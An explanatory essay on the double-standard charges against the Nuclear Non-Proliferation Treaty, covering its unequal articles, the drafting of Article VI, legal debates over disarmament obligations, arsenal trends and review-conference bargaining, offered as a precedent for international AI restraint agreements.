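# Double-standard charges in nuclear nonproliferation as a precedent for AI restraint bargains

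## What did the nuclear treaty exchange, and in what ways is it unequal?

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) commits nearly all the world's states not to acquire nuclear weapons. It opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970. Five members count as nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. They kept their weapons and promised in Article VI to negotiate disarmament. Every other member is a non-nuclear-weapon state. Many of these states have made the double-standard charge ever since, complaining that the five demand of others what they do not do themselves, or that they apply the rules to some countries and spare others.

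The double-standard charge matters for artificial intelligence because people often cite the nuclear example when they imagine states holding back from a dangerous technology, and an agreement modeled on the treaty would face the same grievances. Carl Robichaud, who funds work on nuclear risk at Longview Philanthropy, drew lessons for AI from that example in the magazine Asterisk. He pointed out that only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, although most forecasters of the 1950s and early 1960s thought their spread was inevitable.

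### The terms, article by article

Articles I and II of the United Nations' *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* set different obligations for nuclear-weapon and non-nuclear-weapon states. Under Article I, nuclear-weapon states agree not to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and not to help or encourage non-nuclear-weapon states to make them. Under Article II, non-nuclear-weapon states agree not to receive, make or otherwise acquire them. Neither article stops nuclear-weapon states from building more.

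Article III requires inspections only in non-nuclear-weapon states. Each of these states must conclude an agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that no nuclear material from the country's peaceful activities goes into weapons. All members also promise not to supply nuclear material or specialised equipment to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless the material comes under these inspections.

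The benefit is in Article IV, which affirms an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, within the limits of Articles I and II. Members that are able to help others develop it undertake to co-operate in doing so. Mexico wanted to call this a "duty", but the United States and the Soviet Union both refused, according to *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments* (Burr, 2018), a collection of declassified American documents. The right is also broader than it looks, because a plant that enriches uranium for reactors can also enrich it for bombs. A state can therefore meet all its obligations while being, in Robichaud's phrase, "a screw's turn" from a weapon.

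Article VI commits every party to pursue negotiations in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race, on nuclear disarmament, and on a treaty for general and complete disarmament, which would also cover conventional forces. Lawyers disagree about how much this requires. Ford (2007) argued for a narrow reading in *Interpreting Article VI of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*.

Article IX.3 of the treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, regardless of its conduct or size. China qualifies because it tested in 1964, but India first tested in 1974 and could join the treaty only by giving up its weapons. Changing the date would require an amendment, which any of the five nuclear-weapon states could veto under Article VIII.

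Article X lets a member leave on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. According to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World*, American officials warned at the time that a country could legally reach "nuclear pregnancy" inside the treaty, then withdraw and quickly build a bomb. Article X also gave the treaty a first term of 25 years, after which a majority of members would decide how long to extend it. In 1995 they made it permanent.

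### Why there is a disarmament article, and why it has no deadline

The original idea was much more limited. A 1961 Irish resolution at the United Nations envisaged that states with nuclear weapons would promise not to pass them on, and states without them would promise not to get them. *Disarmament as Politics* (Harries, 2015), a study of how Article VI came about, describes this history.

By 1965 other governments wanted more, and on 19 November the UN General Assembly's *Non-proliferation of nuclear weapons* (1966), usually known as Resolution 2028, gave the negotiators their terms of reference. India's delegate, V. C. Trivedi, went through its principles in the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Thirty-Fourth Meeting* (1967). The treaty should let neither nuclear nor non-nuclear powers proliferate, balance the two groups' responsibilities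 and obligations, and be a step towards disarmament, above all nuclear disarmament. Its provisions should also be effective, which Trivedi took to mean more than expressions of good will.

The two superpowers then negotiated mostly with each other and with their allies. On 24 August 1967 they submitted identical drafts to the Geneva committee they co-chaired. The United Nations' *Disarmament and Related Matters* records that the drafts had a preamble and eight articles. Disarmament appeared only in the preamble, as an intention and a desire.

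American officials had already guessed that this would be hard to sell. In April 1967 Henry Owen, the State Department's head of policy planning, wrote of other countries' "fear of being frozen indefinitely into second class status". Allies felt this fear as much as anyone. Japan's foreign minister, Takeo Miki, told the chief American negotiator in May that it would be difficult to persuade non-nuclear nations to join without some assurance of disarmament. In West Germany the conservative politician Franz Josef Strauss called the treaty a new Versailles "of cosmic dimensions". Harries adds that the allies were pressing Washington for nuclear protection while they lamented the hierarchy, which should temper sympathy for them.

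India and Sweden had earlier proposed a "package deal", in which the promise not to acquire weapons would depend on specific steps by the nuclear powers, such as a ban on all nuclear tests and an end to the production of bomb material. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union made clear that there would be no treaty on those terms.

Mexico proposed a compromise that would oblige the nuclear powers to negotiate disarmament. In the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Thirty-First Meeting* (1967), the Mexican delegate Jorge Castañeda conceded that insisting on specific disarmament measures would amount to opposing any treaty at all. He reasoned that the nuclear powers could not commit to concluding future agreements with one another, but could certainly commit to trying. He called this an "imperfect obligation" because no sanction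 would back it, but still thought it worth more than a statement of intention. His draft article required negotiation "with all speed and perseverance" to end nuclear tests, stop the manufacture of nuclear weapons, and liquidate stockpiles.

Nine days later Trivedi said, on India's behalf, that there was no balance between "a platitude" on one side and "a prohibition" on the other. India wanted every state, nuclear or not, to stop making the weapons. But on the disarmament article, Trivedi came close to Mexico's position. He acknowledged that the nuclear powers would not accept a specific programme and asked instead for an article affirming their solemn resolve, tied to the conference that would review the treaty.

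Most of the vagueness in Article VI comes from cuts to Castañeda's draft. The list of goals was removed because the Americans saw no chance of agreeing on one with the Soviets and would not endorse abolishing nuclear weapons before general disarmament. The phrase "all speed and perseverance" was dropped after the American delegation in Geneva warned that, at a later review, it might let others "charge nuclear powers with failure" to meet their obligations. The Soviet negotiator, Alexei Roshchin, was more relaxed about having an article at all. He told his American counterpart that they would be negotiating in Geneva for many years anyway, so it could do no harm to write that down.

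Sweden secured the last improvements to Article VI. In the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Sixty-Third Meeting* (1968), Sweden's Alva Myrdal observed that the revised article was considerably weaker than Mexico's version. But she accepted that states could hardly bind themselves legally to reach agreements, and that a list of measures might backfire if some other measure became ready for agreement first. She asked instead to insert "at an early date", and to add "nuclear" before "disarmament". The United States agreed, and the State Department's own account says it did so mainly to win support from non-aligned states. "At an early date" is the closest Article VI comes to a deadline, and it applies only to ending the arms race, not to disarmament.

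Myrdal also asked what should happen if a review of the treaty went badly. She suggested that members might then treat blatant disregard of its aims as one of the "extraordinary events" that justify leaving. Harries reports that the nuclear powers rebuffed Sweden's attempt to write this into the treaty, and that the review conferences got no power of redress. In January 1967, a year before Myrdal spoke, a British brief for talks with the West Germans had described a review after five years as a great concession, because it would let non-nuclear states hold a pistol to the heads of the nuclear ones if disarmament had made no progress. The final treaty gave non-nuclear states no obvious way to carry out that threat.

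The General Assembly endorsed the text on 12 June 1968. *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1969), a reprint by the American Society of International Law, gives the vote as 95 to 4 with 21 abstentions. The IAEA's printed list shows Sweden voting in favour and India, Brazil, Argentina and France among the abstainers. India later rejected the treaty, partly because it set no time limit for eliminating arsenals, according to *NPT@50*, published by the Indian defence institute IDSA. *NPT@50* also lists India's objection that the disarmament undertaking was only an "imperfect obligation with no sanction behind it", a phrase Castañeda had used to recommend the clause.

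Harries argues that most of the states that joined the treaty thought it unjust, but accepted it because they thought a world with more nuclear-armed neighbours would be much worse. The promise of disarmament was therefore politically necessary to the bargain, but these states would not block the treaty to get a better promise.

### Three complaints that sound alike

Diplomats tend to group several grievances together as "double standards." The grievances need to be considered separately, because a nuclear-weapon state could fully resolve one without addressing the others.

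The treaty's inequality is partly written into its rules, most clearly those on inspections. Sweden proposed that the IAEA gradually extend its inspections to the civilian nuclear plants of the nuclear powers, but the superpowers left this out of the treaty. The United States and Britain offered in December 1967 to open civilian facilities voluntarily, which narrowed the gap in practice but not in law. Trivedi thought the arrangement was backwards, because if any states deserved suspicion, it was those that had the weapons. The usual defence, that members knew the terms when they signed, is a decent answer to a state that joined, but it doesn't explain why a state should accept a further unequal rule.

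The charge of a broken promise is different because it accepts the rules and objects to how states have carried them out. When the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned most nuclear tests in 1963, they declared in the treaty's preamble that they sought to end all tests for all time and would continue negotiating. Four years later, Trivedi told the committee that the world was further from that goal than before. Negotiators completed a comprehensive ban in the 1990s, but the US Senate blocked ratification. The accused states can still reply that they pledged to seek a ban and to negotiate, and that a state can do both and fail. The wording of Article VI allows the same reply.

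Another kind of inequality is selective enforcement, in which governments apply an equal rule unequally. Japan and Iran are both non-nuclear-weapon states with the same rights under Article IV. In a 1988 agreement, the United States confirmed Japan's right to separate plutonium from spent fuel. Iran's 2015 agreement with six powers tightly restricted its enrichment and reprocessing. Burr argues that political criteria, such as whether a country has ever pursued a weapons programme, have partly set the scope of the right. Iran had secretly pursued one, which is a relevant difference and arguably enough to justify the different treatment. A charge of selective enforcement therefore depends heavily on which countries are compared, and faster disarmament by the five nuclear-weapon states would not help settle it.

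### When unfairness costs something

A legitimacy cost is cooperation that a state loses because others regard its demand as unfair. A complaint can be entirely justified without causing any such loss. Hostile speeches do not count as a legitimacy cost, and neither do protests from a government that then complies.

Evidence that perceived unfairness reduced cooperation has to show first that a government withheld cooperation, whether by declining to sign, refusing extra inspections, refusing to enforce sanctions, or blocking a decision it would otherwise have let through. It also has to show that the perceived unfairness was the reason, rather than security, money or a regional rivalry. The motive is much harder to establish. Private records that match the public reasons would help, as would a comparison of similar states that differ in how fair they think the demand is, or a case where cooperation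 came back once the inequality shrank.

India refused the treaty and called it discriminatory, but fear of China would explain the refusal about as well as resentment does. It is therefore easy to overstate how much the treaty's inequality damaged its legitimacy in India. Harries notes that India was already moving towards a weapon by the mid-1960s. Neighbouring China had nuclear weapons and opposed signing any such treaty, and Trivedi told the committee that this was vital to a country like India. Harries sees a general pattern in which states that objected to the lack of disarmament overlapped uneasily with states that privately wanted to keep the option of a bomb.

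American officials expected to lose support over the treaty's unequal terms, and they took that risk seriously enough to concede wording in Article VI. The concession was modest, a promise to negotiate with no date for disarming. It is less clear whether it won anyone over. Burr thinks that foreign archives could shed light on this, and allows that some governments may already have decided that the treaty served their own security.

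### Carrying the question over to AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A frontier model soon becomes an ordinary one, whereas a nuclear bomb built in 1967 still counts as a nuclear bomb. Robichaud thought computing power was probably the best point of control, because outsiders can locate the large server clusters that training requires. He also warned that it is hard to tell good uses of those machines from bad ones, and that experts had reached no consensus on which AI activities are unsafe. Nuclear inspectors have much less of that problem. A rule against frontier AI would need a threshold that someone keeps revising, and whoever revised it would decide which models each country or company may build.

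An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. Anyone can then download, run and modify the model, and no one can recall it. Developers of closed models keep the parameters to themselves and can cut off a customer's access. Open release is close to the reverse of Article I of the nuclear treaty, in which the states that had nuclear weapons promised not to transfer them to anyone. The parallel is loose, because an open-weight model may be harmless or far less capable than the leading models.

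A restraint bargain is an agreement in which states forgo a dangerous capability in return for benefits, security or matching restraint. The NPT offers all three. Article IV provides the benefits, neighbours' identical promises provide security, as do military guarantees for American allies, and Article VI makes only a weak commitment to matching restraint. An export ban is not a restraint bargain, because the target country has agreed to nothing and gets nothing in return.

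That difference matters for the United States. As of December 2026, it has mostly acted alone to deny other countries chips and model access and has not offered them a treaty, so a request that they forgo frontier AI is still partly hypothetical. If Washington made that request while promoting open AI models itself, other governments might cooperate less because the request looked unfair, or they might complain and go along, as most of them did in 1968.

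## What does Article VI require, and have the nuclear powers done it?

Article VI is a single 48-word sentence. Lawyers disagree about whether it obliges states to try to disarm or to succeed, so a record that looks respectable under the first reading can look like a breach under the second.

Article VI applies to "Each of the Parties to the Treaty", so it binds states without nuclear weapons, such as Fiji, as well as nuclear powers such as Russia. They all undertake "to pursue negotiations in good faith" on two subjects. The first is "effective measures" relating to ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and to nuclear disarmament. The second is a treaty on general and complete disarmament under strict international control.

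Christopher Ford, a lawyer who addressed the 2005 review conference for the United States, relied heavily on these details in *Interpreting Article VI of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*. Only the clause on general disarmament mentions a treaty, so he argued that states can meet the rest by other means, including cuts made without negotiation. He also read "each of the Parties" literally. If the United States is in breach, he wrote, many other members must be too, because they are doing nothing about general disarmament. That argument is fair but limited, because a state with no nuclear weapons has little to offer in a negotiation about reducing them.

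### To try or to succeed

The narrow reading of Article VI rests mostly on the word "pursue". In *Interpreting Article VI*, Ford pointed out that the drafters wrote firm duties elsewhere in the treaty. In Articles I and II, states undertake "not to" do certain things, and Article III repeatedly uses "shall". For disarmament, the drafters chose a verb that allows for negotiations to fail or never start. Ford also argued that because an agreement takes at least two parties, a duty to conclude one would put an honest negotiator in breach whenever the other side stalled. The American negotiator Gerard Smith had read the article the same way, saying that it "does not require us to achieve any disarmament agreement".

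In 1996 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations' highest court, took the opposite view. The General Assembly had asked it whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. In the ICJ's advisory opinion, *Menace ou emploi d'armes nucléaires* (1996), the judges split seven to seven on the main answer, and the president's casting vote decided it. The Court held that using the weapons would generally be unlawful, but said it could not determine whether this was true for a state whose survival was at stake.

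The judges then reasoned that continued disagreement over the legality of nuclear weapons would harm international law, and that complete nuclear disarmament looked like the best way to end it. They held that Article VI goes beyond "a mere obligation of conduct", such as a doctor's duty to treat a patient properly without promising a cure. The Court put it closer to an obligation of result, such as a builder's duty to deliver a house under contract, and called it a "twofold obligation to pursue and to conclude negotiations". All fourteen judges voted for this part of the opinion, including those from the five nuclear-weapon states.

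The Court gave little reasoning for its conclusion. Its passage on Article VI quoted the sentence, stated the conclusion, and then cited General Assembly resolutions and the principle of good faith. It did not discuss the word "pursue" or what the negotiators had said in the 1960s. A speaker in IEER's *Nuclear Disarmament, the NPT, and the Rule of Law* (2000), the record of a conference, was sympathetic to the Court but thought the judges had turned to disarmament because they were dissatisfied with their answer on legality. More recently PNND, a network of parliamentarians who work for disarmament, published remarks from July 2026 that defend the opinion on the basis of good faith, meaning sincere work to attain the goal the parties agreed. That seems a reasonable account of good faith, but sincere work towards a goal is still conduct and can fail to achieve it.

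The drafting history also counts against the Court's finding that Article VI contains a promise to achieve disarmament. Castañeda and Myrdal, who had championed such a promise, both accepted that the nuclear powers could promise only to try. The Court's opinion was advisory, so it does not bind states, and Ford argued that the Court may have exceeded its powers by interpreting an article that nobody had asked it about. When the Marshall Islands later sued over disarmament, the Court dismissed the cases without ruling on what Article VI requires. The opinion still matters politically. Scheinman (2020) reports in *Making Sense of the Nonproliferation-Disarmament Divide* that most non-nuclear-weapon states hold that Article VI obliges the five to achieve disarmament as well as pursue it.

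The second part of Ford's reading is weaker. In the treaty's preamble, the parties express a desire to ease international tension "in order to facilitate" the elimination of nuclear arsenals "pursuant to a Treaty on general and complete disarmament". *Interpreting Article VI* concludes from this that tension has to ease first, which is everyone's responsibility, and that no nuclear power has to eliminate its arsenal before the general treaty exists. This would postpone nuclear abolition more or less indefinitely, since nobody expects a treaty on general disarmament soon.

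This reading matches American policy in the 1960s, but it fits badly with Article VI, which lists nuclear disarmament and a treaty on general and complete disarmament as separate subjects for negotiation. Scheinman reads the article as setting out two pathways, one of which is a nuclear agreement. It is also odd to derive a fixed order of events from a paragraph that only expresses a desire, when Ford discounts the neighbouring paragraph because it only states an intention.

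### A broad reading without the Court

Daniel Joyner, a law professor at the University of Alabama, also read Article VI broadly, but for different reasons. He debated Ford at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, and *Decoding the NPT* (Acton, Ford and Joyner 2011) sets out both positions. Joyner held that nonproliferation, disarmament and peaceful nuclear energy are equal purposes of the treaty, and that good faith means negotiating proactively, diligently, sincerely and consistently. He argued that the nuclear powers had never done this, because their talks had been about arms control, in which states limit or reduce arsenals they intend to keep, and he did not count those as disarmament talks. On his view, arms control treaties alone would not satisfy Article VI, however many the five signed.

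Joyner does not rely on the Court, although people cite the two together. Ford (2011), in *Misinterpreting the NPT*, pointed out that Joyner's book concedes the Court's interpretation was flawed. Ford thought that Joyner had otherwise added qualifiers to Article VI with little legal support. He said that the phrase "three pillars", used for the treaty's supposedly equal purposes, dates only from the 1980s, when American diplomats coined it to draw review meetings away from disarmament. Joyner had also suggested that the breach might entitle non-nuclear-weapon states to suspend the treaty towards the five nuclear-weapon states, and Ford worried that this amounted to permission for anyone to build a bomb.

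Joyner's line between arms control and disarmament looks too strict. Article VI covers measures "relating to" the end of the arms race, and a treaty that caps two arsenals surely qualifies. But he is right that good faith must require something, and Ford agrees with him on this more than the tone of their debate suggests. *Interpreting Article VI* makes compliance depend on whether a state makes a good faith effort towards negotiations. Ford accepted that this judgment is subjective and that analysts must infer sincerity from what a government does.

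Ford also admitted that, on his reading, a state would be complying if it negotiated honestly while an arms race worsened, but technically might not be if it ended the race without negotiating. He preferred the second outcome, as almost anyone would. So even on the best reading of Article VI, compliance is a poor measure of progress toward what most governments want from it, which is fewer nuclear weapons and eventually none.

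### The arsenals

The world had about 70,300 nuclear warheads in 1986 and about 12,187 at the start of 2026, a fall of 83 percent. These estimates come from *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a regularly updated tally from the Federation of American Scientists. Most of the fall happened in the 1990s. The total includes retired warheads awaiting dismantlement, so the stockpile available to the armed forces is a better measure of current strength.

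| State | Deployed | Military stockpile | Total with retired warheads | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 4,400 | 5,420 | Possibly rising |
| United States | 1,770 | 3,700 | 5,042 | Falling slowly |
| China | 34 | 620 | 620 | Rising |
| France | 280 | 290 | 370 | Increase ordered in March 2026 |
| United Kingdom | 120 | 225 | 225 | Ceiling raised in 2021 |
| All nine nuclear-armed states | 4,012 | 9,745 | 12,187 | Usable stockpile rising |

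The worldwide total of nuclear warheads is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling retired ones. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that usable stockpiles grew by roughly 130 warheads during 2025, though part of that increase comes from revising their estimate for Russia after getting new information. The longer trend looks firmer. According to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), a summary of the Stockholm institute's yearbook, the worldwide total is likely to start rising in the coming years as dismantlement slows and new deployments speed up.

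China accounts for much of the recent growth. Kristensen and Korda put its arsenal at about 620 warheads in January 2026, up from 600 a year earlier. American defence officials believe that it has loaded more than 100 missiles into three new silo fields, and it now has more launchers for intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States. SIPRI notes that even if China passes 1,000 warheads by 2030, it will have only about a quarter as many as either Russia or the United States has in its stockpile today. Chinese officials can fairly say that others should cut first, but it is much harder for them to say that they are helping to end the arms race.

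All five are also renewing their weapons. The United States is replacing its land-based missiles, missile submarines and nuclear bombers, and building new bombs for the aircraft. The new land-based missile, Sentinel, is at least four years late and about 81 percent over its original cost, so the Minuteman III missiles it replaces will stay in service until at least 2050. Russia has nearly finished replacing its Soviet-era strategic forces, although its heavy Sarmat missile is more than eight years behind schedule and has failed most of its test launches. Britain plans to buy twelve F-35A aircraft that can carry American nuclear bombs, a role its air force gave up in the 1990s. French President Emmanuel Macron has ordered more warheads, and France will get a new airbase.

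### Treaties and talks

New START, the 2010 treaty that capped American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026, and the two governments have not replaced it. Kimball's *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (2026) points out that this leaves the two largest arsenals without agreed limits for the first time since 1972. The expiry also ended the treaty's official declarations, which had given outsiders some of their best data on deployed forces. In *Our Responsibility to Do More to Address the Disarmament Deficit* (2026), a statement to a conference held from 30 November to 4 December, the Arms Control Association, an American campaign group, was still urging the two governments to return to sustained talks on a successor.

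The treaty banning all nuclear tests is not in force either, about three decades after negotiators completed it. It cannot take effect until every country on a fixed list ratifies it, and nine have not, including the United States, Russia and China. President Donald Trump has threatened to resume American testing. According to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026), the United States has also accused Russia and China of conducting tests.

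Kimball, who writes for the Arms Control Association, concludes that none of the five can credibly claim to be complying with Article VI. Ford's test has to be applied to each state separately, and each government can point to something in its favor. Russia offered to respect New START's limits for another year while it and the United States explored a follow-on agreement. The United States says it has proposed talks among several nuclear powers about transparency, risk reduction and testing. These subjects are worthwhile, but they do not include reductions. China joined Russia in expressing regret that the United States had let New START lapse.

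The five powers' joint action at the 2026 review conference is harder to defend. They had commitments to begin negotiations on disarmament, or even to discuss it urgently, removed from the draft final document. The revised draft called for "constructive dialogue" that might help future talks. A government can decline to promise negotiations and still pursue them, so this does not prove a breach. But no such negotiations were under way, and refusing to commit to any is poor evidence of good faith. The United States and Russia had a strong case under the narrow reading while they were negotiating New START and cutting their forces, but they no longer do.

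### The nuclear powers' defence

Scheinman (2021) notes in *Crossing the Nonproliferation-Disarmament Divide* that the treaty's five nuclear powers cite their deep cuts, along with other arms control measures, as evidence that they are carrying out Article VI. The American arsenal peaked at about 32,500 warheads in 1967, nearly nine times today's military stockpile. According to *Interpreting Article VI*, American planners estimated that carrying out their 1961 war plan in full would kill 285 million people in the Soviet Union and China. Ford thought that anyone who predicted in the 1980s how much the two sides would cut might have seemed mad, and a critic who treats those cuts as nothing is being unfair.

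The second part of the defence is about security. American diplomats argued in 1962 that no nuclear power would give up its deterrent without confidence that potential aggressors were disarming too. Today an American official could point to China's silos and Russia's war in Ukraine. Ford also puts some of the responsibility on all other countries. He argues that new nuclear states start new arms races, so a government that cares about Article VI should be strict with countries such as North Korea and Iran, and should not withhold its help until the five nuclear powers disarm.

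Tension may make disarmament harder, since the biggest cuts came after the Cold War ended, but it doesn't make negotiation impossible. Washington and Moscow agreed on their first limits in 1972, during the Cold War. According to Chatham House, they also worked together to get an agreed outcome from the 1985 review conference, when arsenals were near their peak. Tension justifies keeping the weapons more than it justifies not negotiating, and the five nuclear-weapon states create much of it themselves.

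Allies are the third part of the defence, and probably the most awkward for the critics. Scheinman reports that American allies in Europe and Asia generally welcome stronger nuclear protection, because they fear their neighbours and want an alternative to building their own bombs. Rapid American disarmament might therefore lead more states to build nuclear weapons. Lieber Institute's *Nuclear Weapons Part II* cites NATO's 2022 strategy, in which the alliance says its nuclear forces exist to preserve peace, prevent coercion and deter aggression. Several European governments, including Germany's, said in 2025 that they would like French and British nuclear arrangements to supplement the American one. Even the ICJ said it could not ignore a policy of deterrence to which "an appreciable section of the international community" had adhered for years.

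Some of the same allies complain about slow disarmament. Germany, Japan, Poland, the Netherlands, Canada, Australia and Türkiye were among the twelve countries behind the Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative's *Recommendations for consideration by the 2026 Review Conference of the Parties* (2026), which describes progress on disarmament as inadequate. An ally can consistently rely on American weapons and make much of what the twelve asked for, because those requests would leave the protection in place. They wanted the five nuclear powers to publish figures for their warheads, report on them in a standard form, and develop new verifiable limits. The nuclear powers can still reasonably feel that their allies want it both ways.

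### Counting warheads and judging intentions

More cuts might not settle the argument, because the two sides look at different evidence. The nuclear powers compare their warhead counts with those of the 1980s, while critics want to know whether these states ever intend to give up the weapons.

In Harries's account, intentions matter so much because Article VI's main political contribution was to make clear that the treaty's inequality was supposed to be temporary. Several American allies had refused to accept a permanent treaty in the 1960s, and Italy's ambassador called the idea an "iron corset". The treaty's limited first term made their sacrifice look somewhat conditional. The permanent extension in 1995 gave members more security, since no neighbour's promise would run out, but it removed the reassurance of a limited term. Since then, the expectation that the division between nuclear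 and non-nuclear states will end one day has rested entirely on Article VI. Harries therefore thinks it critical that a stall in progress not look permanent.

Critics also care about whether cuts can be reversed, which warhead counts don't show. The United States has dismantled thousands of warheads, but according to Kristensen and colleagues it stores roughly 20,000 of their plutonium cores. Britain planned to reduce its stockpile to no more than 180 warheads by the mid-2020s but apparently never did, and in 2021 it announced a ceiling of 260 instead. The Arms Control Association says in *The NPT Review Conference Must Address the Disarmament Deficit* (2026) that France's planned increase violates the principle of irreversibility endorsed by earlier review conferences.

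Even one-for-one replacement of old weapons sends a similar signal. A government that buys a missile submarine expects to use it for decades, and Kristensen and colleagues conclude that all the nuclear-armed states appear committed to keeping their weapons "for the indefinite future". The nuclear powers can answer that an old arsenal is less safe than a new one and that letting missiles decay is not a way to disarm. That is a sensible reason for some of the spending, but it doesn't explain new types of weapon or higher ceilings.

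Warhead numbers are also getting harder to check. Britain stopped publishing the size of its stockpile in 2021, and France announced in 2026 that it would do the same. Governments that cite these numbers to defend their disarmament record weaken that defence when they stop publishing them.

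## How have treaty members used slow disarmament as leverage?

States without nuclear weapons can't make the NPT's five nuclear powers disarm, but they can withhold their agreement at the treaty's review conferences, which are held roughly every five years under Article VIII. A government that thinks the five have neglected Article VI can demand a promise in exchange for its agreement. This worked to some extent in 1995, 2000 and 2010, although the nuclear powers later kept only some of the promises. The conferences of 2015, 2022 and 2026 all failed because of disputes about the Middle East, Ukraine and Iran.

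### What a veto is worth

The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Materials related to the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026) reprints the draft rules of procedure. Each state has one vote, but on substantive matters members must make every effort to agree by consensus. If they fail, the president must defer any vote for 48 hours and keep looking for a compromise. After that, a two-thirds majority of those voting can decide, as long as it includes a majority of the states taking part.

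Non-nuclear-weapon states could easily outvote the five nuclear-weapon states. They have not done so, probably because a review conference document can't amend the treaty. The document is useful because it shows what governments have accepted. If the majority pushed through a disarmament plan, the vote would show only that the nuclear powers had rejected it.

The consensus rule gives every member a veto, including the nuclear powers, and failure hurts them less than it hurts members without nuclear weapons. When a conference ends without a document, the treaty stays in force, so Mexico still has to accept inspections while France keeps its missiles. A threat to block is useful only when the nuclear powers want something from the conference, such as support for stricter inspections, criticism of a suspected violator, or a show of unity behind the treaty.

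At the early conferences, non-nuclear-weapon states mostly used their leverage to put complaints on the record. According to UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, the first conference, in 1975, reached consensus on a declaration written mainly by its president. Governments attached their own reservations and interpretations to it. In 1985 members agreed on a final document that openly recorded their disagreement over the lack of a test ban, an agreement one scholar called a "bogus consensus". The conferences of 1980 and 1990 produced no final document, and the test ban was a main point of dispute at both.

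### The price of a permanent treaty

In 1995 the treaty's first term was running out, and members had to choose whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. The United States had resolved to accept only an indefinite extension. Many members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a large grouping of mostly developing countries, were disappointed with progress on disarmament. According to the Arms Control Association's *The NPT in 1995*, they feared that a permanent treaty would let the nuclear powers keep their arsenals forever and escape accountability.

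NTI's *The NPT Review Process*, a tutorial from an American nonproliferation group, records that some non-nuclear-weapon states wanted to extend the treaty for a fixed 25 years, rather than indefinitely, to keep pressure on the nuclear powers. South Africa, which had recently given up its own bombs and joined the treaty, had earlier explored a series of 25-year extensions, but few other non-aligned countries were interested. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament organisation, reports that South Africa then came to support indefinite extension, partly under pressure from the United States and its allies.

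Scholars disagree about how much that pressure mattered. In *Birth of a norm champion*, Onderco and Van Wyk argue that earlier work overstated its influence and neglected South Africa's own debates, including a split between its diplomats and politicians.

South Africa supplied the idea for the trade. It proposed a set of principles on nonproliferation and disarmament, which it described as a "lodestar" and not an amendment to the treaty. Together with Indonesia, it linked the extension to these principles and to a stronger review process. The Arms Control Association's *South Africa and the 1995 NPT Review Conference* reports that the conference president, Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, later ranked this proposal as the second most important factor behind the result, after the members' shared resolve to extend the treaty in some form.

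Dhanapala combined the extension, the principles and the new review process into a package of three decisions, which the conference adopted without a vote. A separate resolution dealt with the Middle East. Arab governments objected to making the treaty permanent while Israel stayed outside it with nuclear weapons, and 14 of them had submitted a draft that put pressure on Israel. The conference adopted a weaker version, which the United States, Russia and the United Kingdom formally proposed, according to the Acronym Institute. It called for all states in the region to join the treaty and accept inspections, and for practical steps towards a zone free of weapons of mass destruction. In *The Bomb Wins Again*, Rauf (2026), who served on Canada's delegation and helped draft the new review process, calls this resolution an essential part of what persuaded the Arab states.

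The non-aligned states had less leverage than this list of concessions suggests. Extension needed only a simple majority, and Canada had already gathered most members behind a resolution for a permanent treaty. Dhanapala told delegates as he presented the package that a majority clearly existed (United Nations, 1995). The dissatisfied states could not have prevented the extension, but they could have forced a vote. The nuclear powers were presumably willing to make concessions to avoid one, because a large minority of states that had just voted against a permanent treaty would have been poor partners in enforcing it.

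This may also explain why the nuclear powers conceded so little. *A subtle call to greatness*, a study of American policy at the conference, concludes that the states that wanted to make extension conditional on progress towards disarmament "were decisively defeated". The package supports that conclusion, because the extension is a separate decision with no conditions attached and would survive even if the nuclear powers ignored all the principles. The nuclear powers also did not accept any common verdict on their past conduct. According to the Acronym Institute, the conference failed to agree on a declaration reviewing the treaty's first 25 years because of a "bitter deadlock" over nuclear disarmament.

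The procedural part of the bargain fared best. Members agreed to hold preparatory meetings in each of the three years before a review conference, and have broadly done so. Negotiators finished the test ban treaty by the 1996 deadline set in the disarmament principles, but it has never entered into force. The principles also called for talks on a treaty to stop the production of nuclear material for weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week*, a handful of states have kept those talks from starting since the mid-1990s. The Middle East resolution has achieved the least. Israel remains the only state in the region outside the treaty, and it has declined to attend the yearly UN conference on a weapons-free zone that began after a General Assembly decision in 2018.

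### Did the non-nuclear states give away their leverage?

Supporters of the package called it "permanence with accountability". *Transparency and Accountability at the 2026 NPT* (2026), from the British think tank BASIC, explains the phrase as an exchange in which non-nuclear-weapon states gave up some of their leverage and wanted better ways to hold the nuclear powers to account. They got more meetings for that purpose but no way to impose a penalty if the meetings went badly.

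Other experts defend the decision to extend the treaty indefinitely. The PIR Center (2025), a Russian think tank, collected several of their views for the decision's thirtieth anniversary. One thought the extension critical to the long-term health of the nonproliferation regime. Another expected that members could concentrate on carrying out their commitments once the treaty's survival was no longer in question. That expectation has proved too optimistic, but the first argument still holds because a permanent treaty offers security.

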